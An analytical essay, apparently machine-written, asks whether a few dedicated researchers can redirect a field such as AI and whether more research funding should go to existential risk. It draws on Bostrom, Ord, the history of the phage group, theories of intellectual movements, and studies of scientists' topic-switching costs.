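# Whether a few dedicated researchers can redirect a research field, and how much research should go to existential risk

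## The two claims and the terms they use

The research direction of a scientific field is the distribution of its people, money and attention over questions and methods. In artificial intelligence (AI), for example, some researchers train larger models, some build robots, and some try to find out why models fail. This distribution usually results from what laboratories hire for, what conferences accept, what funders pay for and what students think will get them a job, rather than from a single authority's decision.

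Two claims recur in the writing of people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something about as bad. Most of them think the AI field puts far too little into preventing such a disaster. The *small-group claim* is that a few dedicated researchers can redirect a research field, AI in particular. The *larger-share claim* is that a much larger part of research resources (money, people, computing) should go to questions of existential risk. A person can hold both, since the first is about what is possible and the second is about what ought to happen. Both matter when someone decides how to spend a research budget.

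### Existential risk and the research that addresses it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to destroy its potential drastically and permanently. Besides extinction, Bostrom included permanent stagnation (humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have), flawed realization (humanity develops the technology but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of its value) and subsequent ruination (humanity develops the technology without that flaw but later loses everything). *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book for general readers, defined existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

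Even a new dark age would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity could recover from it. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord said that the Black Death may have killed one in ten people worldwide but posed no real existential risk, because civilisation survived even in Europe, which lost about a third of its people.

Existential-risk research is research whose stated aim is to understand or reduce such risks. The definition relies on stated aims because the concept of existential risk is partly a value judgement. Bostrom pointed out that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but calling a future "flawed" requires some view of what a good one would contain. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether the risk it addresses is existential. Using stated aims avoids that disagreement,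 but it misses useful work that goes under another name and includes work that is existential-risk research only in name.

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and a good deal of it concerns harms far short of extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses a narrower term, "AI existential safety", for preventing AI from posing risks that matter morally at least as much as human extinction. Much of the work on existential safety is about *alignment*. A system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

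Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. It differs from safety research in its intention but not always in its results, since a method that makes a model do what its user meant also makes the model more useful. In *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2022) calls alignment and capabilities "very much positively correlated". Anyone who counts safety researchers therefore has to say how they distinguish the two kinds of research.

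### Redirecting a field, and three things that resemble it

A redirection is a lasting change in a field's research direction that would not have happened, or would have happened much later, without the people credited with it. Anyone who claims one therefore needs evidence that the change lasted after the campaign or grant ended, and some account of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the person, group or grant in question.

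Founding a field is probably easier than redirecting one in one respect, because nobody has to give anything up. Burden and colleagues date the start of formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (in 2000) and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (in 2005). Neither founder needed established AI researchers to drop their projects. Yudkowsky's institute did change its own direction, though. Its original mission was to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to the safety problems that such an AI would pose.

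Speeding up a field does not change how its research is distributed. If a government doubles every line of a field's budget, results arrive sooner but the research direction stays the same. The boundary between speeding up and redirection is blurry when a field changes topic earlier than it otherwise would have. A change that comes twenty years early is a redirection and one that comes six months early is not, but there is no obvious cutoff between them.

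Restraining a field means reducing some kind of work, as a moratorium does, whether or not anything replaces it. People who agree about the danger disagree about restraint. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord advised against trying to slow technology down. He thought that other countries would move ahead of those that held back, and that the small number of people who care about the long-term future would mostly annoy those they hoped to persuade. He preferred that they work on humanity's capacity to make wise collective decisions. *Reshaping the AI Industry* counts slower progress among the benefits of redirection, because every hour researchers spend on alignment is an hour they do not spend on capabilities. This is true of capabilities researchers who switch, but less clearly true of newcomers who go straight into safety work, since they might otherwise have chosen an unrelated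 career such as medicine.

### The small-group claim in four premises

1. A few people decide what a field works on.
2. A small, committed group can persuade those people, or can become those people.
3. The change will last.
4. The change will point the way the group intended.

A group has redirected a field only if all of these conditions hold. It is not enough to win over the field's leaders for two years, or to cause a different change from the one the group wanted.

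Ruthenis's essay is a useful example of the argument because it touches on every premise and states the weak points openly. Ruthenis wrote it for people already worried about AI, and complained that they had worked on the technical problem but made hardly any effort to change what the AI industry does.

*Reshaping the AI Industry* observes that the top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one, that a few very large corporations fund most of the progress, and that a few companies and states control most of the computing power. It concludes that a campaign would have to convince "just a few people" to double the time available before dangerous AI arrives. Productivity, funding and control of computing are separate kinds of power. A brilliant researcher may have no say over what anyone else studies, and the person who controls thousands of processors may be an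 executive who has not written a paper in years. The premise is about control of topics, so the productivity of top researchers supports it only if other researchers follow them.

Ruthenis distinguishes two ways of reaching those people. "Macro" appeals try to change what the whole industry regards as respectable, while "micro" appeals target particular leaders, if necessary with arguments tailored to one very important person. Ruthenis is more optimistic about micro appeals, mainly because a campaigner can tell whether they have worked and can try again. But the targets have already heard about AI risk and dismissed it. Drawing on a paper about changing public opinion, Ruthenis says that new facts and beliefs do little to move people who know a subject well, whereas *framing*, which changes the weight they give to things they already believe, works better the more they know. A failed attempt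 also leaves the listener better informed and harder to persuade next time.

Besides argument, Ruthenis discusses drawing in researchers with better pay, more interesting problems and easier entry into the field, but doubts that these would attract the very top researchers. Ruthenis also relays a proposal by Logan Riggs to pay leading machine-learning researchers to spend three months on alignment, with a very large prize for solving it. The researchers would be expected to fail, and to learn from failing how hard the problem is.

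Agreement among researchers does not by itself redirect a field. Koen Holtman, commenting under Ruthenis's essay, thought that many researchers and managers might well accept that long-term AI risks need more work, but that most of them would not change careers over it.

Ruthenis also worries that the change might not last. Victories won by the micro route could be "washed away by a paradigm shift". Most of the leading figures in older, rule-based AI lost their positions once machine learning took over, and today's leaders may lose theirs too. Ruthenis answers in *Reshaping the AI Industry* that the leaders' views would "quickly trickle down" to everyone else, and that the field's structure would probably survive even if its leaders were replaced. The essay is more pessimistic later, where Ruthenis observes that carefulness tends to fade as organisations decay and people's values drift.

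Ruthenis challenges the premise about the intended direction most strongly when discussing governments and the public. A campaign for some measure may produce the opposite measure, or the right one in a useless form. Ruthenis's examples are badly aimed bans full of loopholes, and safety committees made up of yes-men. Researchers paid to work on alignment might also go in the wrong direction, by solving a trivial version of the problem and disagreeing that it is trivial.

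Ruthenis's essay says that getting the industry to take AI risk seriously is both necessary and sufficient for survival. John Wentworth disputed both halves in another comment on the essay. He argued that it wouldn't be sufficient because even a fully committed industry would only delay the danger. The technical problem would remain, and computing would keep getting cheaper until somebody built an unsafe system in a basement. He also doubted that it was necessary, since a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would probably be ahead of the industry on capabilities and so might not need its consent. Ruthenis replied that "sufficient" had meant sufficient for the existing safety community, which could then leave the solving to others, and this narrows the claim to something testable. The small-group claim is that a few people can redirect the field, which can be true even if the field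 then fails.

Ruthenis has since given up on part of this programme. In a February 2025 follow-up, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis credits earlier persuasion with some major wins but argues that more papers and demonstrations aimed at machine-learning researchers have almost no value, because nearly all the researchers who care have made up their minds. Ruthenis recommends informing the general public instead, and mentions a new framing for researchers but considers it unlikely to work. One commenter disagreed, saying that machine-learning researchers revise their views on these questions all the time.

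### The larger-share claim in four premises

1. The stakes are very high.
2. Current effort is small.
3. More effort would lower the risk.
4. Institutions can find the money and the people, and can use them well.

Bostrom estimates the stakes by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of ordinary length, which would be lost in an existential catastrophe. Even a minute reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe therefore has a very large expected value. This conclusion also rests on two ethical assumptions, which Bostrom states openly. The first is that the value of lives adds up, and the second is that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. A reader who rejects them may still think extinction terrible, for instance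 because it would end a project that generations have shared, but will not reach such a large expected value. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at 10 to 20 percent, and says that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called *maxipok* from these stakes. Under maxipok, people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok puts reducing existential risk ahead of other altruistic aims, but it does not set the fraction of a research budget that should go to that work.

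For both philosophers, the claim that current effort is small was close to plain observation. Bostrom compared the number of academic papers on various topics and was struck by how few dealt with existential risk. Ord, who had previously worked on global poverty, came to regard the risks to humanity's future as just as urgent and "even more neglected". At a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that we spend less on securing our long-term potential than on ice cream.

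Bostrom also offers an economic explanation for the shortfall. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit and has an incentive to let others pay. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot contribute. If he is right, the shortfall will not go away with time.

The argument that more effort would help starts with Ord's claim that people can deal with the worst risks because people create them. This shows at most that reducing those risks is possible. Bostrom is more guarded. He says that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution, and he warns that clumsy precautions could raise the total risk, for example if governments used speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security services. Researchers also cannot learn by trial and error about a catastrophe that permits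 no second attempt.

Bostrom's most specific warning is that institutions might spend new funds on relatively minor risks that an established discipline can study with familiar methods. They might pass over machine superintelligence or future synthetic biology, which would require "a more inconvenient shift in research focus". They might also spend the money on global disasters that carry little or no existential risk, again leaving the neglected questions without new funding.

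### One budget, two claims

Suppose a field has 50,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 work on safety. This matches the 1-to-49 ratio of safety researchers to others that Ruthenis quotes for AI, without vouching for it. A foundation has $100 million to spend in one year and wants more safety research. It could make a thousand ordinary grants of $100,000, each paying for one researcher for a year. Or it could offer ten heads of large laboratories $10 million each to change what their groups work on.

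Suppose that 400 of the thousand grant-holders would have worked on safety anyway, so the grants add 600 researchers. The ten leaders match that if each brings along 60 people who would not otherwise have moved. If only three of the ten agree, those three must bring 200 each. Someone who accepts the small-group claim will find these numbers easy to believe, and may add that a head count understates the value of recruiting leaders, because they contribute many times as much as the average researcher. A sceptic will ask how the foundation knew which ten to choose, and what happens in the second year. The two claims compete in this case because the foundation can spend its $100 million only once.

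The two claims combine when the small group is trying to change the share of research that goes to existential risk. *Reshaping the AI Industry* describes a scenario in which every researcher gives 2 percent more of their time to alignment. In the invented field, 2 percent from each of the other 49,000 is the equivalent of 980 full-time researchers, which nearly doubles the original thousand. Ruthenis grants that twice the hours need not mean twice the progress. A $100 million grant programme would not reach 49,000 people, but a handful of people who set the norms at the main laboratories or got a law passed conceivably could. The essay's list of outcomes worth seeking includes laws that require major AI laboratories to spend a fraction of their budgets on safety.

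Bostrom's worry about convenient topics also links the two claims, because if a larger share of research went to existential risk, a few determined people might be needed to keep it focused on the hard questions. A small group could also redirect research without increasing that share. For example, it could move the thousand safety researchers from one method to another, which would change the direction of safety research without affecting the work of the other 49,000 people in the field.

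## How small groups have started new lines of research

Sociologists have studied the small groups behind new scientific specialties since the 1960s. A specialty is a line of research with its own problems, training and jobs, and is usually much smaller than a discipline such as biology. In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared several groups that had made major changes in their disciplines. These groups had acknowledged leaders, a geographical centre and a fairly short period of intense activity. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), Mullins examined one of them, the phage group, in detail. Its members were physicists and biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria.

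### From a shared idea to a specialty

Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012) describes the four stages that, according to Mullins, a successful group passes through. In the first, at least two established scientists, who may never have met, come to see a problem in the same new way. Mullins called them a *paradigm group*, borrowing "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, who used it for the shared assumptions and model solutions that guide research in a field.

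In the *network* stage, like-minded scientists in groups of two or three regularly discuss current work, publish together and take on students. The network develops further only if it has an early research success. A successful network may write a programme stating what its members will work on and how.

The network becomes a *cluster* when it gathers around a few key people at one or a few institutions and its members start to think of themselves as a group. A cluster normally has at least three scientists with doctorates, plus graduate students. Few scientists in any field train graduate students, and those who do usually carry out most of the research. A cluster is still fragile because it depends on personal ties and people move on quickly.

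If the students succeed, they take jobs elsewhere and the cluster disperses. It becomes a *specialty* once institutions regularly train and hire people for this kind of work, and much of the community spirit then disappears.

Mullins thought that a group needed a theoretical programme, someone to organise its members, a place to train students, money and some luck. Harvey objects that Mullins never explains how money reaches some groups rather than others, and supports his general model with only a few unsystematic examples. The phage group cannot serve as a test of the model, because Mullins derived the model from it.

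### The phage group

Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist. In 1931 a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship took him to Copenhagen to work with Niels Bohr. Physicists had found that light behaves as a wave or as a stream of particles, depending on the experiment, and Bohr wondered whether biology had a similar limit. Perhaps an experimenter could observe an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but never as both at once. In the biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Hayes (1993) describes this idea as the turning point of Delbrück's career.

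In 1937 the foundation offered Delbrück an unsolicited second fellowship. By then the Nazi authorities had judged him too politically immature for a university career in Germany. He went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study fruit fly genetics but found the jargon too hard to master. He started working on these viruses, called phages, only after he missed a seminar by Emory Ellis and went to ask what he had missed. Phages suited his interest in how genes copy themselves because a single particle infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles.

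Salvador Luria, a physician from Turin, fled France in 1940 when the Germans invaded. According to SNAC's *Luria, S. E. (Salvador Edward), 1912-1991*, he took a research post at Columbia University with Rockefeller backing and then spent a year with Delbrück on a Guggenheim fellowship. Caltech dates the phage group to Luria and Delbrück's meeting in 1940, but adds that the group had little importance until after the war.

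Luria and Delbrück had their early success in 1943, when they showed that bacteria become resistant to phage by mutation. Luria's idea was to compare many separate cultures. If resistance arises by mutation before the bacteria are exposed to phage, a culture where the mutation happens early will contain many more resistant descendants than one where it happens late. The number of resistant bacteria should then vary between cultures far more than chance sampling would explain. Luria wrote to Delbrück about this, and according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, two weeks later Delbrück sent back a complete mathematical theory for the experiments.

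Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could not compare results. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty" under which everyone would concentrate on seven phages that infect the same strain of bacteria. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants to the first course had to pass a mathematics test.

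Hayes's memoir, as printed in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), contains the best figures on the group's growth. The course ran for 26 consecutive years and taught well over 400 people. About 130 attended the first ten courses, and at least 30 of them (about 23 percent) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Hayes says only that the course must at least have confirmed an interest these students already had, so some of the 30 would presumably have entered the field anyway. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and continued there every year through 1981, with hundreds of participants.

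Delbrück accepted a chair at Caltech in December 1946, and his laboratory became the group's second centre. Up to 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. Many of the American members later worked for a time at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, which became the group's European centre. Delbrück told an interviewer that "the phage group wasn't much of a group", and that it was one only because its members all told each other what they were doing. He said he had copied this openness from Bohr's circle.

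The last stage fits Mullins's model less well. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, writes that molecular biology had no societies or international congresses of its own, and that most university departments with that name were attempts to combine existing departments. The field got a journal in 1959, but the idea came from a publisher, Kurt Jacoby of Academic Press, who had to persuade the scientists that it was worth supporting.

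### What the Rockefeller Foundation paid for

The mathematician Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural-science division. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the foundation's experimental biology programme under him from 1933 to 1951. Weaver wanted to apply the tools of the physical sciences "to the problems of living matter" (quoted on the foundation's page *Warren Weaver comes to the Foundation*), and in 1938 he named this work molecular biology. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959.

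The foundation had supported both Delbrück and Luria before the phage group existed, but it didn't choose phage research. Delbrück's 1937 fellowship was for a visit to study fruit flies, and Weaver's programme covered far more than viruses. The foundation's money helped create the conditions in which such a group could form.

In the early 1950s Weaver began to move much of his division's money to agricultural research, according to *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, a forum post that credits the foundation with helping to create molecular biology. The field kept growing even as its first large patron turned to other research, which is fairly good evidence that the change had become lasting.

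It is harder to tell what would have happened without the phage group. Olby describes several lines of work that did not depend on Delbrück. At Leeds, W. T. Astbury's laboratory was taking X-ray photographs of proteins and nucleic acids in the 1930s, and Linus Pauling was studying how proteins fold. James Watson, who proposed the structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953, came from the phage group, but Crick belonged to a Cambridge laboratory. Molecular biology would almost certainly have developed without the phage group. But Olby credits the group with a decisive part in launching the field's second phase, which concentrated on genes and the information they carry. Most plausibly, the group led the field to focus on genes earlier and more strongly than it otherwise would have.

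The group's work also did not produce the kind of discovery Delbrück had hoped for. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, whose book *What Is Life?* made Delbrück's early model of the gene famous, predicted that the study of heredity would reveal "other laws of physics". Delbrück had been looking for something similar since his time in Copenhagen. Crick, by contrast, said that the modern movement in biology aimed to explain all of biology by physics and chemistry, and the structure of DNA turned out to need no new laws. The group succeeded as a movement even though its founder did not find what he had started it to find. The fourth premise of the small-group claim requires that a change go in the intended direction, so this counts as a partial success at most.

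Molecular biologists later tried to redirect funding within biology. In 1968, a working group under John Kendrew called for more funds and new centres of excellence in Britain. Some biochemists were outraged, and a committee of the Biochemical Society replied that molecular biology was very much part of biochemistry. By then, more than twenty years after the first course at Cold Spring Harbor, the movement's members were advising governments.

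### Four propositions about intellectual movements

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross drew on research into social movements to develop a theory, consisting of four propositions, to explain how new specialties and schools of thought arise. They defined a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars.

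1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to what they see as the main tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as funding, jobs, rare equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when its members have more places, such as laboratories, conferences and summer retreats, where they can spend time with potential recruits.
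4. Its success depends on how well its members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people in the field.

Most of this fits the phage group. Cold Spring Harbor fits the third proposition almost perfectly, and Schrödinger's book provided the framing for physicists, many of whom moved into biology after reading it. The first proposition fits less well. Bohr had very high status, but he was a physicist, and Delbrück thought Bohr did not know enough biology. The group's most useful ally inside the field was Milislav Demerec, director of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, who switched from studying fruit flies to bacteria and phages and helped others do the same.

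The propositions describe what makes success more likely, so one case that doesn't fit does not refute them. They are also loose enough that a reader who already has a successful movement in mind will nearly always find some resources and some framing in its history. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a commentary on the theory, argues that "general theory" is too grand a name for a set of helpful conditions, and that the theory explains little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes.

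In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In the interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said the most obvious users of the theory were scientists who want to change the direction of their field. He thought the belief that the best new ideas drive science was largely mistaken. He said new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and the ideas that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. His example was climate research, where good data and a good theory had not been enough against opponents who organised first.

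Frickel said the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for changing a field. He pointed out that case studies provide little information about the wider political and institutional forces behind a movement. He also suspected that movements come in waves, since several new social sciences appeared in the 1930s and universities created programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If timing matters that much, an able group may fail because it started in the wrong decade, and a mediocre group may get credit for a change that would have happened without it.

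### Small teams and disruptive papers

People who believe small groups can start new lines of research often cite *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised for patents, now usually called the disruption index. It is based on whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite the older work that paper built on.

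The index sorts later papers into three kinds. Let *a* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A value near 1 means later authors treat the paper as a new starting point. A value near −1 means they nearly always cite it together with its references, as they would a paper that develops existing work. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite only its references, and two cite both. The index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4), or about 0.33.

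Wu, Wang and Evans found that larger teams produced less disruptive papers, patents and software. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it also appeared within individual careers, with the same person tending to produce more disruptive work in small teams than in large ones. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own work was recognized later, if at all.

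Critics have since found that the index responds to things other than ideas. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in 2024 that it falls when reference lists get longer. In the example above, suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. Two of the six papers that cited only the new paper now also cite one of its references, and four more papers enter the count because they cite one of the added references. The index becomes (4 − 4) / (4 + 4 + 8), which is zero, though the paper's ideas are the same. In their own analysis, Petersen and his colleagues found that the effect of team size was very small and reversed for teams of eight or more. Missing data can raise the index, because a cited paper whose references are absent from the database automatically scores 1.

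Even a perfect index would be weak evidence for the small-group claim. The paper in the example scores 0.33 but has only eight citations, too few to redirect a field. The index also doesn't measure jobs, grants or students, which is where a field's research direction shows. Nor does the number of authors on a paper measure the size of a movement. The resistance paper of 1943 had two authors, but the phage group's influence came from dozens of small teams that had agreed to work on the same seven viruses and met every summer.

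### How large a committed minority has to be

Some experiments have measured how much a determined minority can sway a group. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, set up ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired people up and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, earning a little money if the two names matched and losing some if they did not. Eventually everyone in a group was using the same name.

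The experimenters then brought in people who were told to use the same new name every time, whatever their partners did. Most of the others switched to the new name when this committed minority made up about a quarter or more of the group, but the old name survived when the minority was smaller. The researchers' mathematical model had predicted a threshold near 25 percent, though the threshold in the model rises with the number of past rounds people take into account.

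In the hypothetical field of 50,000 researchers used earlier to compare the two claims, a quarter would be 12,500 people. The 1,000 safety researchers make up only 2 percent. If the experiment applied directly, it would be strong evidence against the idea that a few dedicated people can redirect AI research.

The experiment's result probably does not apply directly to the choice of research topics. People in the experiment had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others were using it, whereas scientists have evidence to consider, and skills, equipment and reputations that they would lose by changing topics. Scientists also do not all need to agree. The phage group never had to win over a quarter of all biologists, and researchers on neural networks pursued a minority approach for decades while most of the AI field did something else. Finally, people in the experiment met random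 partners from the whole group, but members of a small scientific movement can spend most of their time with each other and recruit students who have no old topic to give up.

The result should apply better to conventions within a small specialty. The phage treaty resembles the naming game, since the main reason to use one of the seven agreed viruses was that other people used them. The eight people at the 1947 meeting would have been a quarter of a specialty with 32 members. A committed group might similarly change the standard tests or publication customs of AI safety research without changing the rest of AI.

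### The groups that failed

All the evidence from successful groups has a selection problem, because historians write about the groups that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small groups try to start a specialty and ten succeed. All ten had a charismatic leader and a summer school, but so did 60 of the 90 that failed. Only about 14 percent of the groups with both succeeded, but someone who reads the ten histories will conclude that a charismatic leader and a summer school make a group succeed.

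Nobody seems to know how often such groups fail. Harvey reports Mullins's view that most have no effect on the course of science, but gives no failure rate. Frickel and Gross paid deliberate attention to failed movements, but nine years later Frickel told Muehlhauser that he was still looking for a way to identify movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods. He hoped to make that his next big project.

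Delbrück later tried to start a second line of research. Around 1950 he decided that phage research was in good hands and turned to how organisms sense their surroundings. He tried to build a group around *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light. He had the same summer laboratory, a greater reputation and, from 1969, a share of a Nobel Prize. But according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, the new group grew slowly and no other member of the phage group joined it. Eight workshops over twelve years, each about two months long, attracted a little over 100 people. By the time of Delbrück's last paper, in 1981, the group had good evidence about what kind of molecule detects the light but had not identified it.

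The fungus was probably a large part of the problem, because a cross between two strains took several months to produce offspring, whereas a phage multiplies in half an hour. Two cases can't prove much, and the second group did produce useful science. Still, if Delbrück's leadership had been the main cause of the first success, the second group should have done better than it did. A tractable problem may matter as much as a determined leader, and a group that picks its problem because of the danger involved can't be sure that the problem will be tractable.

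Muehlhauser later collected more cases for the funder Open Philanthropy, in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He found that the obvious methods of building a young field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, had often worked. His cases were not a random sample either, but they included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which both fell far short of their founders' hopes. Advocates of cryonics freeze people who have died, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Cryobiologists did not want to be associated with the practice, and in 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a rule letting it refuse or expel members who promoted it.

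Molecular nanotechnology also went wrong, but it can be mistaken for a success because nanotechnology received so much money. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. The United States government started a large National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, but most of the money for nanotechnology paid for chemistry, materials and electronics at very small scales. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly that Drexler's machines could not work.

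## Why most researchers stay on their topics, and what it costs to move them

When Max Delbrück left phage research to study a fungus, no other member of the phage group went with him. Most scientists would have stayed too. Leading scientists discourage newcomers from entering their subfields, a researcher who changes topic loses money and citations, and scientists in a large field tend to overlook new ideas. Economists and sociologists have measured all three effects, most closely in the life sciences.

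### Leading scientists

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. Such deaths remove leaders for reasons usually unrelated to how their subfields are doing.

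The 452 scientists came from a list of 12,935 with exceptional funding, citations, patents or honours, roughly the top 5 percent of academic life scientists in the United States. The 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. For each one, the economists took the papers from the last five years of life that listed the scientist as last author, the position life scientists give to the head of the laboratory. A search algorithm from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, then found articles closely related to each paper, and these made up a subfield. One paper by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz led to 72 related articles. The deaths affected 3,076 of these small subfields.

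The economists compared the subfields that had lost their leaders with 31,142 others, built in the same way around living scientists of similar age whose papers had appeared in the same journals and years. They needed the comparison because most such subfields shrink over time anyway. In an invented example, outsiders publish ten papers a year in each of two subfields. The leader of one dies, and a few years later outsiders publish 9.8 papers a year there and 9 in the other. Output has fallen in both, but in the subfield that lost its leader it is about 9 percent higher than it would have been without the death.

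Azoulay and colleagues found that the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield after the death than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase grew each year, and after five years it fully offset the co-authors' decline. The overall change was about 5 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

Most of the extra papers after the deaths came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere. Their papers were cited unusually often, and the number that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent of biomedical papers rose by about 38 percent. These scientists did not publish more in total, so the new papers replaced work they would have done on other topics.

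It is less clear why these people had stayed away. The stars' control over grants and journals seems to explain little, because in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited a journal. The star's eminence mattered more. After the death of a star with above-median career funding, papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 18 percent, compared with about 1 percent after the death of a less well-funded star. The economists conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, even without the star doing anything to stop them.

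A star's former colleagues may keep outsiders away even after the star dies. The increase in outsiders' papers was smaller where these colleagues sat on grant panels or wrote many editorials, and where an unusually large share of the subfield's citations went to its own papers. But these are correlations, and some of the differences are estimated too imprecisely to rely on.

These findings give some support to the claim that a small group can redirect a field. A few people influence what others work on, and a subfield's direction shifts when a leader is gone. But the shift is modest, and the subfields were small, averaging fewer than 80 articles. The study also measures what happens when a leader is removed, whereas a campaign to redirect a field would try to convert leaders and keep them. The co-authors' decline suggests that close colleagues depend on a leader for their topic, so some might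 follow a leader who changed topics. But if eminence alone deters outsiders, a famous researcher who takes up AI safety may discourage others from trying different approaches to it.

### What scientists want in return for changing topic

Most NIH grants pay for projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues calls for research on set topics, such as brain tumours in children, and reserves roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call. The economist Kyle Myers used several hundred calls from the 2000s to estimate *switching costs*, meaning what a researcher loses in time, output or standing by moving to a new topic. In the biomedical sciences, some of the cost comes from equipment, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. Much of the rest comes from specialised knowledge that loses its value when a researcher changes topic.

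Myers measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications with the same PubMed algorithm. For two documents *a* and *b*, the similarity score is

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ

where the sum runs over all topics *j*, and the weight w is higher when a document mentions the topic often and when few other documents mention it at all. More exactly, the weight contains the factor √(1/f), where f is how frequently the topic occurs in the whole literature. If "vaccine" occurs in one document in a hundred and "Zika virus" in one in ten thousand, the factors are 10 and 100. Each document contributes its own factor, so when other things are equal, two documents that share "Zika virus" gain 100 times as much similarity from it as from sharing "vaccine".

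Myers then looked at who applied. If scientists were equally likely to apply to a close call and a distant one only when the distant one offered four times as much money, the price of the extra distance would be a fourfold increase in funding. His actual model is more complicated because larger budgets also attract more competitors, which reduces each applicant's chance of winning.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that getting scientists to work on even "marginally different topics" takes a substantial amount of funding. According to an estimate in the article's appendix, scientists would need about four times the expected grant money to find a project one standard deviation further from their current work as attractive as the closer one. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys.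 A close next project would be a test of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV.

The similarity of a call's topic to scientists' past work influenced who applied far more than the size of the budget did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts the few scientists who were already doing nearly the same work. This is close to Bostrom's worry that institutions would spend new money for existential risk on whatever familiar methods can handle. That can happen without bad faith, because the easiest way for researchers to answer a call is to propose the version of the topic most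 like their last project.

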